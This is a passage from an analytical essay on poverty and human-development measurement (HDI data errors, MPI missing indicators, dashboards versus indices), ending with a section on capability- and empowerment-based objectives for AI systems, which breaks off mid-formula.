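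The postal survey has the same ambiguity. People without a degree reported fewer gaps between capability and functioning. They may have had fewer options beyond what they were already doing, or they may have had options that they did not think of as theirs. People in poor health reported more gaps. They may have chosen to do less than they could, or they may have overestimated what they were "able" to do. The survey cannot separate these explanations because its only information about each person's opportunities comes from that person.

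More concrete questions would help. Someone else can check whether there is a clinic within an hour's journey, what it charges and whether it treats unmarried women. A person's answer about feeling "settled and secure" is much harder to check, and comparing it with outside facts will not always show who is right, because she may know about an obstacle that the outsider has missed.

### When a functioning is good enough

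There is a good defence of the official indices, which is that almost every parent who can feed a child does so, and a badly undernourished child therefore almost certainly lacked the opportunity to eat well. The argument is stronger still for small children, because for them the functioning itself is what matters. A baby cannot choose to fast, and adults have a duty to see that it is well nourished, whatever options it has on paper.

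For adults, the defence depends on two numbers. Let d be the share of people who lack the opportunity for some functioning, and r the share of everyone else who decline it. Among all those without the functioning, the share who had no opportunity is

d / (d + (1 − d) × r)

Suppose 30 percent of adults in a poor region cannot get enough food, and 1 percent of the others are undernourished by choice. Then 98 percent of the undernourished lacked the opportunity to eat enough, and body weight is an excellent proxy for that opportunity. In a rich city where only 0.5 percent cannot get enough food and 1 percent of the others are undernourished by choice, the figure falls to 33 percent. If 2 percent of citizens are unable to vote and 30 percent of the others stay at home, only about 6 percent of non-voters lacked the opportunity, so turnout is a very poor measure of who could have voted.

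The defence therefore works best where deprivation is common and people rarely decline what is on offer. Some evidence on physical abilities fits this pattern. *Better assessment of physical function* compared people who answered "Are you able to" questions with people who answered "Did you" questions about the same activities. For walking outdoors on flat ground, 65 percent of the first group said they could do it without difficulty, and 60 percent of the second said they had done so. The gap was wider for hammering a nail, at 72 and 50 percent, presumably because many people who could do it had no reason to.

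Nussbaum notes that people may reasonably turn down goods such as leisure, which some give up for their work, and sex, which some give up for a religious life. Groups may also turn down these goods at different rates. If one community fasts more than another, an index of functionings will show the first as poorer even when both have the same access to food. Al‐Janabi found that reported functioning varied more with health, while reported capability varied more with education. A health service might therefore choose different priorities depending on which measure it used, even though most individual answers agreed across the two measures.

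Sen's compromise is "refined functioning", which describes what a person does together with the alternatives she had. Fasting is then a different functioning from starving, because the person fasting could have eaten. A survey could approximate this cheaply by asking people why they lack a functioning. A woman who did not vote might answer that she was not interested, that she had no transport or that her husband forbade it.

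That follow-up question would still miss people who have the functioning but no alternative to it. In another version of Foster's example, Jill becomes a teacher because her society has ruled out engineering and most other careers for women. She has a profession and a salary, so no indicator of functioning would show anything wrong. To detect the lack of choice, the survey would have to ask women who became teachers what else they could have been.

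## Missing, old and household-level data

An international index can include a question only if many countries already ask it. Data limits kept the global poverty index to three dimensions, and the World Bank leaves health and security out of its own multidimensional poverty measure for a similar reason.

Data limits also shape the indicators that an index does include. The child mortality indicator uses mothers' answers, because most surveys do not ask men when a child was born or died. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few surveys, such as those of Argentina and Thailand, do not record these dates. In those countries, a child's death counts however long ago it happened, while elsewhere it stops counting after five years.

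### Errors in the Human Development Index

In 1994 the economist T. N. Srinivasan argued that the data behind the first Human Development Reports were too weak for the comparisons UNDP made with them. Many poor countries had no recent figures for literacy or life expectancy, definitions differed between countries, and international agencies filled the gaps with estimates. If a country does not register most deaths, for example, demographers may estimate its life expectancy from surveys of child deaths and a standard pattern of mortality at older ages.

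UNDP has since dealt with part of the problem. From 1999 it published past values of the index recalculated from revised data, which makes comparisons over time more reliable, and in 2010 it replaced adult literacy with years of schooling. Countries that never collected some of the data still have gaps.

Researchers could also use the revised data to estimate the errors. *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) compared the data UNDP originally used between 1990 and 2006 with later data for the same years. In 2000, UNDP put Portugal's HDI for 1975 at 0.73, below Venezuela's, but by 2006 it had raised that figure to 0.79, well above Venezuela's.

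At the time, UNDP classed scores below 0.5 as low human development, scores of 0.8 or more as high, and those in between as medium. The study estimated how many of 99 countries could be in the wrong category for three reasons.

| Source of error | Comparison | Countries in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies revise the data | Original and revised data, with the same formula | 11% |
| UNDP changes the formula | Old and new formulas, with the same data | 21% |
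| UNDP keeps its cutoffs after changing the formula | The cutoffs in use and cutoffs equivalent to those of 1990 | 34% |

For data revisions, the method has four steps:

1. For each year, calculate a country's HDI from the original data and again from the revised data.
2. Square the differences and average them over the years. This gives the variance of the country's error.
3. Assume that the true score follows a normal distribution around the published 2006 score, with this variance, and find the probability that it belongs in another category.
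4. Add up the probabilities for all 99 countries. The total is 10.4 countries, or about 11 percent.

Countries near a cutoff are most at risk of being misclassified. Togo, whose score of just under 0.50 put it in the low category, had a 45 percent chance of belonging in the medium one. This could matter because the drug company Merck gave discounts of up to 90 percent to countries in the low category and 75 percent to those in the medium one. Mauritius, at 0.80, had a 50 percent chance of being in the wrong category even though revisions had barely changed its scores. India's score of 0.700 in the 2026 report is similarly close to a cutoff.

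The 11 percent is probably an underestimate. The method treats the latest data as correct, so uncorrected errors add nothing to the variance. Revisions changed Malawi's scores much less than South Africa's. Malawi's original figures may have been better, or agencies may have had less new information to correct them with.

The 34 percent results from a change of formula, not from inaccurate statistics. In 1990 Morocco and Egypt scored close to the lower cutoff of 0.5. The formula that UNDP adopted in 1999 would have given them 0.54 and 0.56 on the same data, so Wolff and colleagues argue that the cutoff should have moved to 0.55. By the same reasoning, the upper cutoff should have fallen from 0.8 to 0.7. The 34 percent are the countries with scores between the old and new cutoffs. This figure depends heavily on how equivalent cutoffs are defined. A referee suggested cutoffs that would keep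 as many countries as possible in their original categories, which gave 0.62 and 0.76. UNDP has since replaced both old cutoffs.

The study also estimates that the average country's rank is off by nine places. Most of this error comes from changes of formula, which account for 86 percent of the variance when the study combines them with data revisions. The estimate probably exaggerates the effect of these changes on ranks. If a new formula lowered every score by 0.07, the ranking would stay the same, but the method would treat the 0.07 as random error and change the order of the countries.

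### When a survey lacks an indicator

The global poverty index uses a single survey for each country. If that survey lacks an indicator, the other indicators in the same dimension share its weight. The 2022 survey in Bangladesh did not record cooking fuel, so each of the five remaining standard-of-living indicators has a weight of 1/15 instead of 1/18.

Two invented households show how this can change who counts as poor. The first has a child out of school, cooks with wood, and is deprived in sanitation and housing. The second cooks with gas and is deprived in the other five standard-of-living indicators, but not in health or education.

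| Household | Score with all ten indicators | Score without cooking fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Child out of school, wood stove, poor sanitation and housing | 1/6 + 3/18 = 0.33 (poor) | 1/6 + 2/15 = 0.30 (not poor) |
| Gas stove, all other standard-of-living deprivations | 5/18 = 0.28 (not poor) | 5/15 = 0.33 (poor) |

A missing health or education indicator has a larger effect because each of those dimensions has only two indicators. If a survey has no data on nutrition, child mortality carries the full one-third weight of the health dimension, which equals the poverty cutoff. Everyone in a household where a child has recently died counts as poor, even if the household has no other deprivation.

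Gaps within an indicator are harder to notice. The Bangladeshi survey also did not ask how long it takes to fetch water, so a household with a safe well an hour away counts as having safe water. Alkire and colleagues publish these details for each country, along with standard errors. The standard errors cover the uncertainty from interviewing a sample of households, but not from missing questions or the age of the survey.

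### One score for the whole household

Alkire and colleagues write that they had to give everyone in a household the same score because of the data available. Surveys weigh only some people, and many households have no child of school age. Applying one member's result to the others gives every person a value for every indicator.

In an invented family, Omar finished ten years of school and his wife Samira never went. Their son attends primary school, and their daughter, who is two years older, stays home to do housework. Because Omar has more than six years of schooling, nobody in the family counts as deprived in years of schooling, including Samira. Because the daughter is out of school, everyone counts as deprived in attendance, including her brother. The family's score would be the same if Samira had gone to school instead of Omar, and if the son stayed home instead of the daughter.

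This is partly reasonable, because Omar can read a letter or a medicine label for Samira. But the index gives her full credit for his schooling, which can't get her a job or help her leave him.

The index therefore cannot compare women with the men they live with. According to *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (Alkire and Selden, 2026), the published breakdowns include one by the gender of the household head. If Omar is the head, Samira's circumstances count towards the results for households with male heads. The surveys record each person's schooling separately, so researchers can study gaps like the one between Omar and Samira, but only outside the index.

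Nutrition raises a different problem, because surveys don't weigh everyone. UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS), which supply about half the countries in the index, almost always measure only children under five. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States funded until 2025, usually also measure women aged 15 to 49. In some countries, such as Egypt, the DHS leave out women who have never married.

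If nobody in a household is eligible, the index classes the household as not deprived in nutrition. A 62-year-old widow who lives alone and does not get enough to eat would usually count as adequately nourished. She also cannot be deprived in school attendance or, in most surveys, child mortality, because no one in her home is the right age. Her score can come only from years of schooling and the standard of living, so it cannot exceed 1/2.

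The same rules complicate the comparison between children and adults. In the 2025 edition, 27.8 percent of children were poor, compared with 13.5 percent of adults. Some of this difference may arise because adults who live without children have fewer ways to count as deprived. Children also have the same score as their parents, so the comparison shows that poor households tend to have more children, but not whether those children eat less or more than the adults they live with.

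### What the 2026 edition measured

Countries carry out their surveys in different years. To get a global total, the index multiplies each country's poverty rate by its population in a common year:

number of poor people = H × population in the common year

The 2025 edition used population figures for 2023 and surveys dating from 2013–14 to 2024. Suppose a country's population grew from 10 million in 2014 to 13 million in 2023, and its latest survey, from 2014, found that 40 percent were poor. Applying that rate to both years, the index would show the number of poor people rising from 4 million to 5.2 million. If the rate had actually fallen to 30 percent by 2023, the true number would be 3.9 million, slightly fewer than in 2014.

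Alkire and colleagues admit that treating the old rate as current is a strong assumption. They argue that using a common year allows totals for regions and for the world, and that governments which have reduced poverty have a reason to run a new survey. The assumption seems reasonable for a rough total, but it makes changes between editions hard to interpret.

The October 2026 edition is a good example. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the number of poor people at 1.2 billion, 51.5 million more than in the previous edition on a like-for-like basis. Only 13 of the 108 countries had new surveys. Global Issues' *Rise in poverty is 'a wake-up call for the world'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, attributes the increase to those 13 countries and to new population figures for the others.

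| Countries | Added to the number of poor | Share of the rise | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 without new surveys | 15.8 million | 31% | Updated population estimates, with unchanged poverty rates |
| 13 with new surveys | 35.7 million | 69% | Changes in poverty rates, population and indicator coverage, combined |

UNDP does not break down the 35.7 million any further. Some of it comes from population growth, because Angola and Zambia both have more poor people than before although their poverty rates fell. Another part, of unknown size, comes from differences in the indicators that old and new surveys covered. So population growth probably explains more than 31 percent of the rise, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the rise reflects people becoming poorer.

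Population growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The share of people who were poor rose from 18.3 to 18.9 percent, a difference of about 38 million people in a population of 6.3 billion. Population growth alone, with each country's poverty rate fixed, would change the global share only slightly. This is a rough check because the two editions cover slightly different sets of countries. Nigeria probably contributed a lot, since it has a large population and both its poverty rate and its number of poor people have increased.

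The timing is also uncertain. A new survey replaces one that may be several years old, and the change could have happened at any point between them. UNDP dates Nigeria's reversal only to the 2020s. In October 2026 the reported total rose from one edition to the next for the first time, which does not necessarily mean that poverty rose during the previous twelve months. UNDP's administrator called the increase "a wake-up call for the world". It would be more exact to say that poverty had risen in Nigeria and fallen in Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan, and that 95 countries had no new measurements.

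Thirteen is not an unusually low number of new surveys, since UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* (2025) also had new data from 13 countries. At that rate, replacing the surveys for all 108 countries would take more than eight years. The figure for India, the most populous country, is still based on interviews from 2019 to 2021, according to the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi.

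Trends within a country are more reliable when researchers first make the indicators in its old and new surveys match. According to UNDP, 33 of the 89 countries with matched data have halved their index value in fewer than 15 years. But these trends can be old too. China's reduction, the fastest of these, took place between 2010 and 2014.

### The end of the Demographic and Health Surveys

The US government stopped funding the DHS in January 2025. Since 1984, the programme had carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries, using standard questionnaires and giving free access to the data (Abdel Ghany, 2026, *Written evidence* to the British Parliament). The website came back on an interim basis in July 2025, so researchers could obtain old surveys again, but the programme of new surveys did not restart.

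The DHS supplied the data for 44 countries in the 2025 edition of the poverty index and four of that edition's 13 new surveys. The Human Development Index also depends on DHS data. Abdel Ghany reports that for 86 countries the DHS was the only source of annual estimates of child or adult mortality, and demographers need such data to estimate life expectancy where countries do not register deaths.

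The US State Department has since invited funding applications under its new global health strategy, including for population-based surveys. KFF's *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism* notes that no awards are public and that nobody yet knows what the department will fund. Some countries can pay for their own surveys, as Mexico and Peru do, and others may be able to rely on MICS. But a country that moves from the DHS to MICS will usually stop weighing adult women. Its nutrition figures could then improve because they no longer include underweight women.

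Statisticians can fill some of the gaps. The World Bank has developed a method that combines results from different surveys to estimate poverty when one survey lacks an indicator or when a year has no survey. The method performed well where the bank could check it against observed data, but such checks will be possible less often as new surveys become rarer.

The poverty index will probably deteriorate gradually. Since 2019 each edition has excluded surveys that were 13 years old. By the 2025 edition this rule had removed Somalia, Syria, South Sudan and Ukraine, where war makes new surveys difficult and current information especially valuable. If the rule doesn't change, a country whose last survey was in 2018 will remain in the index through the 2030 edition. Until then UNDP will apply the 2018 poverty rate to each new population estimate, so if the population grows, the reported number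 of poor people will rise every year, whatever is happening to poverty there.

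## One index or a dashboard

When a survey has no question on cooking fuel, that indicator's weight in the poverty index has to shift to other indicators, which can change who counts as poor. This happens only because the index adds its indicators together. A dashboard reports them side by side, so a missing figure leaves a blank and doesn't affect the others. Sen opposed combining everything into one number when UNDP was planning the HDI, but a friend changed his mind.

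### Haq's case for a single number

The friend was Mahbub ul Haq, an economist and former finance minister of Pakistan, who was preparing the first Human Development Report. According to an IMF (2004) profile of Sen, Haq asked him for help in 1989 and wanted a single number rather than a set.

Haq argued that only another single number could compete for attention with gross national product (GNP), the usual measure of national income at the time. He thought people who want to know how a country is doing look for a summary, and GNP gave them one. If UNDP offered them tables on health, schooling and poverty, they might read them with interest, but they would go back to GNP for the summary. According to Sen's obituary of Haq in The Independent, Haq had doubts about such a crude index before he persuaded himself. He told Sen that they needed a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as the GNP",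 but less blind to the social side of people's lives.

Sen changed his mind when he saw how the press received the report. Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005) quotes him as saying that newspapers rarely noticed UN reports, but virtually every newspaper in the world covered this one. His account is good evidence that the report attracted attention, though not that any government changed its policies.

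Sen never came to think the index was accurate. Outlook India's *For Statisticians Only* recounts that in the 1999 report he called it "crude" and admitted that he had seen little merit in it at first. In his obituary of Haq, he wrote that the reports' main contribution was their range of indicators and detailed analysis. In *Introduction by Amartya Sen*, written for a later report, he again praises the wealth of information about how people live and what freedoms they have. If he is right, the index is useful mainly because it gets people to read the reports' tables.

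### Keeping the indicators apart

The main attraction of a dashboard is that its designers do not have to say how much income makes up for a lost year of life. If UNDP had published life expectancy and income separately, nobody could have accused it of valuing a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents.

Each indicator in a dashboard is also useful by itself. A health ministry can act on a rise in child deaths, but a fall in the HDI could come from health, schooling or income, and the ministry would have to check the index's components to find out which. Each indicator in a dashboard can also come from the best source available, whereas the poverty index has to take all ten of its indicators from one survey.

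A dashboard can also help with adaptive preferences. Suppose people in one district score 0.8 on life satisfaction and 0.4 on nutrition, while people in another score 0.6 on both. Both districts average 0.6. A reader who sees the separate scores can tell that people in the first district are contented but badly fed, the combination that worried Sen.

But whoever uses the dashboard still has to make trade-offs. If a minister can afford either a clinic or a school, she has to decide which matters more, and a dashboard lets her do so without writing down her reasons. Long lists also make selective reporting easy. Suppose a government publishes 31 indicators, and each has an even chance of improving in any year, independently of the others. The government will have at least ten improvements to announce in more than 98 percent of years, even if it has achieved nothing. Real indicators tend to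 move together, so the true figure would differ, but a government with a long list will usually have some improvement to report.

### The same dashboard for two different villages

Most seriously, a dashboard cannot show whether deprivations fall on the same people. For example, two villages, Ashby and Corley, might each have four people.

| | Ashby | Corley |
|---|---|---|
| First person lacks | Nutrition | Nutrition, schooling, water and electricity |
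| Second person lacks | Schooling | Nothing |
| Third person lacks | Water | Nothing |
| Fourth person lacks | Electricity | Nothing |
| Every dashboard entry | 25% deprived | 25% deprived |
| M0 (equal weights, k = 1/2) | 0 | 0.25 |

Ashby and Corley have identical dashboards but different values of M0. In Ashby everyone has a deprivation score of 1/4, which is below the cutoff, so nobody is poor and M0 is zero. In Corley one person has a score of 1 and the others have zero, so H is 0.25, A is 1 and M0 is 0.25.

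A defender of dashboards could reply that both villages have the same four deprivations to put right. That is a fair point for an engineer planning wells and power lines. It is less convincing for anyone who cares how bad a person's life can get, since hunger makes it harder to study and a lack of schooling makes it harder to earn enough for food. The villages may also need different kinds of help, since four separate services could deal with Ashby's problems, while the person in Corley may need one agency to deal with all of hers together.

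Breaking the dashboard down by sex, age or district helps only if the statistician chooses a group that the worst-off people belong to. A more reliable solution is to add a measure of overlapping deprivations, such as M0. But M0 requires some of what the dashboard was meant to avoid: weights, a poverty cutoff and answers to every question from the same people.

M0 alone does not fully describe the overlap either. If two people in a third village each had two of the four deprivations, M0 would also be 0.25, but H and A would both be 0.5. A dashboard that includes M0 should therefore show H and A beside it.

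### Ranking only the clear cases

Sen proposed a middle course between choosing one set of weights and refusing to combine anything. His method ranks one situation above another if it is better under every set of weights that someone could reasonably defend. If those sets give different orderings, the two situations are left unranked.

The four people in the earlier example valued a unit of literacy at between 1/5 and 1/2 of a unit of health. If any weight in that range is reasonable, more than five units of literacy always outweigh one unit of health, fewer than two never do, and amounts in between can't be ranked against it.

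The same approach works for three dimensions. Suppose people agree only that health, education and income should each get at least a quarter of the weight. The three most extreme weightings then give one dimension half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Every other permitted weighting is a weighted average of these three, so a region that leads under all three leads under every permitted weighting.

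| Region | Health | Education | Income | Score with half on health | Half on education | Half on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| South | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.538 |
| East | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.700 |

South comes last with every weighting tried, even though it has the best education score. North and East stay unranked, because East is ahead only when income gets half the weight. A government that wants to help the worst-off region can therefore choose South without knowing which of the other two is doing better.

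The result depends on which weights count as reasonable. If people could put all the weight on education, South would come first under that weighting, and none of the three regions could be ranked against another. Someone still has to set the limits, but people can agree more easily on a range than on an exact weight. In the test of the global poverty index on 105 countries, almost 90 percent of pairwise comparisons held under alternative weights. UNDP could publish those and mark the other pairs as unranked, though the table would then lack the simplicity that Haq wanted.

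The method also needs each person's deprivation score, because averaging the dashboard entries gives 25 percent for both Ashby and Corley under every set of weights. The person in Corley who lacks everything scores 1 under any weights, so M0 there is 0.25 at every cutoff. In Ashby the four scores add up to 1, so M0 can never exceed 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only if every deprivation with a positive weight is enough by itself to make a person poor. People who disagree about the weights and the cutoff can therefore agree that Corley is at least as poor as Ashby.

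### The UN expert group

In 2024 governments asked the UN for a limited number of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), and the UN appointed 14 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, to choose them. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 cover people's current well-being, six cover equity and inclusion, and six cover the resources that sustain future well-being. The indicators include healthy life expectancy, loneliness and air pollution, and nearly half of the 31 come from the Sustainable Development Goals.

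The group included the multidimensional poverty index to capture overlapping deprivations. This deals with the problem of Ashby and Corley, but only for the deprivations the index covers. The global version has no data on loneliness or crime, for instance, so it cannot show whether the people who are poor also feel lonely or unsafe.

The experts thought a dashboard was good for finding particular strengths and weaknesses, but poor at showing whether a country was better off overall when some indicators rose and others fell. They recommended developing a few headline measures to go with it. After long discussion, they could not agree on any, so they described two as examples.

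One adjusts household income for inequality. The group left the formula open, but a simple version would use the Gini index G, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all:

adjusted income = income × (1 − G) / (1 − G*)

Here G* is a fixed reference level, which the group would set at the global median in a base year. If G* is 0.36, a country with an average income of $10,000 and a Gini index of 0.45 would score $8,594, while a country with $9,500 and 0.30 would score $10,391. The group liked this option because the data are widely available. But it leaves out health and schooling, so life expectancy could fall by five years without affecting the score.

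The other illustration starts from the same adjusted income and reduces it when a country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or some other dimension. If the benchmark were the median country, improvements above the median would not raise a country's score, even if they added five years to its life expectancy. The size of each reduction would depend on people's preferences, much as in the equivalent income measure of Fleurbaey, who was one of the group's advisers. Researchers have estimated suitable weights for life expectancy but not yet for some of the other dimensions.

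The group's discussion of weights suggests why agreement was difficult. The group calls equal weights, like those in the HDI, transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Weights from experts or public consultations depend on who takes part and how questions are asked. Preferences are hard to measure, and statistical methods hide the value judgements. The group suggested that the UN consider a scientific committee to continue the work.

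### Is simplicity enough?

Many people still find Haq's argument persuasive. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed published reactions to the group's proposals and found that the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators. Other commentators warned that a single figure could defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP. *Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index (MLSI)* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) already proposes a headline measure to rival GDP, called gross national sustainable development.

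However, the history of the HDI suggests that a single number is not enough. UNDP has published the HDI since 1990, and governments still rely mainly on GDP. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP attributes this partly to GDP's simplicity, but also to its place in laws, policymaking and finance, the number of competing alternatives, and weak political incentives to change. GDP also comes out every quarter, while several of the indicators on the proposed dashboard are two to four years out of date.

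The experts conclude from countries such as New Zealand, Ireland and Italy that broader measures last when governments build them into their budgets and routine work. The number of indicators may matter less. Britain tracks 59 indicators through its Treasury's guidance on appraising policies, according to the United Nations (2026). A government can therefore work with a long dashboard, though this example does not show that the dashboard has changed its decisions.

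Talks between governments began in May 2026, and Spain and Malaysia now lead them. More than 160 governments, organisations and other contributors sent in their views over the summer. According to the paper that followed in September, some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. In November the United Nations announced a plan for further consultations, leading to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

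### Nature as a separate index

UNDP faced a similar choice when it wanted to include people's relationship with nature in its 2026 report. It left the HDI as a measure of health, education and income, and created two new indices. According to NDTV Profit, the Nature Relationship Index measures whether people in 152 countries and territories have access to nature and whether they respect and protect it. The Planetary Hazards Index covers exposure to extreme heat and humidity, drought, extreme rainfall, flooding, tropical cyclones and wildfires.

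Keeping nature separate makes it easier to see that countries with the lowest and highest human development score about the same on the nature index, averaging 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. If UNDP had made nature a fourth, equally weighted part of the HDI, a country with an HDI of 0.9 and a nature score of 0.61 would drop to 0.82, and a country with 0.5 and 0.62 would rise to 0.53. The gap between them would shrink from 0.40 to 0.29 without anyone in the poorer country living longer, learning more or earning more. Comparisons with earlier years would also become harder, as they did when UNDP changed the formula before.

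The new indices still involve trade-offs, because each combines several things. They may also get less attention than the HDI. Reuters' *UN report shows historic low in progress on human development* gives the HDI figures near the top and mentions the new indices only further down.

Separate national figures also bring back the problem of overlap. Countries with a low HDI tend to face more environmental hazards, but this pattern does not show whether floods and droughts strike the poorest districts within them. UNDP's *Towards Peace with Nature*, a preview of the report, describes a subnational version of the hazard index. It maps where severe hazards and low human development coincide, so that governments can direct help there.

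## AI objectives built on capabilities or options

Officials use UNDP's hazard maps to decide where to send help, but an AI system with a measure built into its objective uses that measure itself to choose what to do. Researchers have developed two definitions of benefit for AI systems that do not rely on people's choices or ratings. One follows Sen and Nussbaum and defines benefit by whether a person can still live above certain minimum levels. The other defines it by how many outcomes a person can bring about, whatever those outcomes are. With either definition, someone still has to decide what counts, how much it counts, where any cutoffs lie and how to add up the results for different people.

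### Capability thresholds

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set out a mathematical model of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone. Their notation is similar to that of the bicycle example. A person's resources, her characteristics and the society she lives in together determine Q, the set of lives open to her.

They then add a threshold for each basic capability, and offer Nussbaum's ten as an example of what the basic capabilities might be. Write r(b) for the levels of basic capability that life b gives a person, and θ for the minimum levels. The lives that meet every minimum are

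Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ for every basic capability }

The model's first condition is that an interaction with an AI system must not leave Q* empty.

Suppose Ruth is 80 and has four possible ways to live. The table shows how each life rates on two basic capabilities, health and affiliation, each with a threshold of 5. It also shows how well each life serves Ruth's own goals, independence and time with her family.

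| Life | Health | Affiliation | Independence | Time with family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own home, with a visiting nurse | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Sheltered flat | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Daughter's house | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Care home | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Life in the care home falls below the threshold for affiliation, so Q* contains the other three lives. If an AI system that schedules nurses cancelled Ruth's visits, two lives would remain in Q*, so the condition would still hold. The condition would fail if only the care home were left, however good the health care there.

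London and Heidari acknowledge that this condition is weak, so they add another that protects what Ruth values. They keep her ratings for independence and family as a vector, where many models would combine them into one number. One life ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The care home ranks below the other three lives, which are not ranked against each other. The added condition is that, for each of those three, Ruth must afterwards still have a life available that is at least as good for both goals.

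This condition is very strict because it doesn't use weights. Suppose a planning system finds Ruth a flat next door to her daughter, rated 8 for both goals, but the city funds it by ending her nursing visits, so she can no longer stay in her own home. Ruth would prefer the new flat unless independence had more than 80 percent of the weight. The interaction still fails the condition, because none of her remaining options scores 9 for independence. That is a sensible precaution when nobody knows Ruth's weights, since she may care about little besides independence. But a public service would find it hard to change at all if it could never withdraw anyone's best option for any goal.

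Competition between people raises a similar problem. Suppose two applicants could each have had the same job, and for each of them it is part of one of the best lives open to them. A hiring tool that picks one closes off that life to the other, so the condition, read literally, forbids picking either. London and Heidari leave the question of whose claims come first to later work. For products with many users, they suggest using common or average life plans, but warn that such a product could help many people who are already privileged and miss those who need it more.

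### Where the thresholds come from

London and Heidari do not say how high the thresholds should be. Their model lets the thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach a level that others can. But those characteristics also include acquired skills such as reading, so the formula would permit a lower threshold for someone who never went to school, which they surely do not intend.

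Requiring every threshold at once applies the union rule from poverty measurement to what people could do. Many poor people may have no life open to them that meets all ten of Nussbaum's minimums, so their Q* is already empty and an AI system cannot empty it. London and Heidari say that in such cases a system should at least not further reduce a person's access to basic capabilities.

They also distinguish a person's considered values from whatever she happens to want at the time. Satisfying a passing want is only a weak benefit, as when a smart speaker saves its owner from reaching for a phone. A meaningful benefit improves the person's basic capabilities or the best lives open to her. They assume her considered values are fixed, so their model does not cover a system that gradually changes those values.

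Sugden's worry about outsiders who override people's wishes gets a fairly careful answer. London and Heidari allow it only if four things are true:

- the outsider knows what the person would choose if well informed;
- she is unaware of some fact that would change her choice;
- there is no way to tell her in time;
- the burden on her is not out of proportion to what she would otherwise lose.

Pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train meets all four. London and Heidari expect such cases to be rare and think AI systems should avoid overriding people wherever possible. But they accept some uses, such as software a person installs in advance to cut off scam calls, or a car that brakes when its driver is distracted.

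The model is meant to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. They also say that they do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with it, which would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. The model is therefore a standard for people who review a system, and turning it into a training objective would require most of the missing numbers.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, offer a non-mathematical version and apply it to audits of medical AI. They also start from Nussbaum's list, and note that her threshold is unclear. They advise looking at the conversion factors that determine whether a tool helps its users. An auditor can follow this advice without settling the thresholds, but it gives no method for choosing between two tools that help different people.

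### Empowerment as control over outcomes

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that needs no list of capabilities. They called it empowerment and defined it as the channel capacity between actions and later states of the world. Engineers use the same quantity for the amount of information that a telephone line can carry. In symbols,

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

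where a is the person's action, s′ is the later state and p(a) is how often she takes each action. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

Suppose a person can press one of two buttons, after which one of two doors opens.

- If each button always opens its own door, her empowerment is 1 bit.
- If each button opens the wrong door one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits.
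- If both buttons open the same door, or each opens either door half the time, it is zero.

The calculation doesn't depend on what is behind the doors. She would get the same 1 bit whether one room held food and the other medicine, or both were empty.

An assistant can therefore aim to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what she wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well and then goes wrong at a point where the programmer had a decision to make. The method, called Empower, trains the assistant to stop there:

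1. Take a program that a person wrote and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of the person's own text was.
3. Multiply these probabilities together until the product falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and no further.

If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. Writing predictable text gives the programmer little control over the outcome, so the assistant writes it and the programmer reaches the next real choice sooner.

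In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31 percent more often and deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues also used a second language model to play the programmer on difficult coding problems. Empower raised this simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline that used ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

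These are good results for a method that uses no human ratings in training, although 18 people is a small sample. They do not show that the programmers could do more afterwards in any wider sense. The study measured what people preferred and accepted, so its test of the objective still depended on preferences.

### A measure of human power

Channel capacity takes no account of whether a person can work out which button she needs. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace it with a count of the goals that people could actually reach. A goal is a set of states of the world that someone might want, such as being in a particular place. For each goal g, the AI system estimates V(g), the probability that the person would reach it if she tried, given her habits, her mistakes and how other people are likely to behave. Her power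 in bits is

W = log2 of Σ_g V(g)^2

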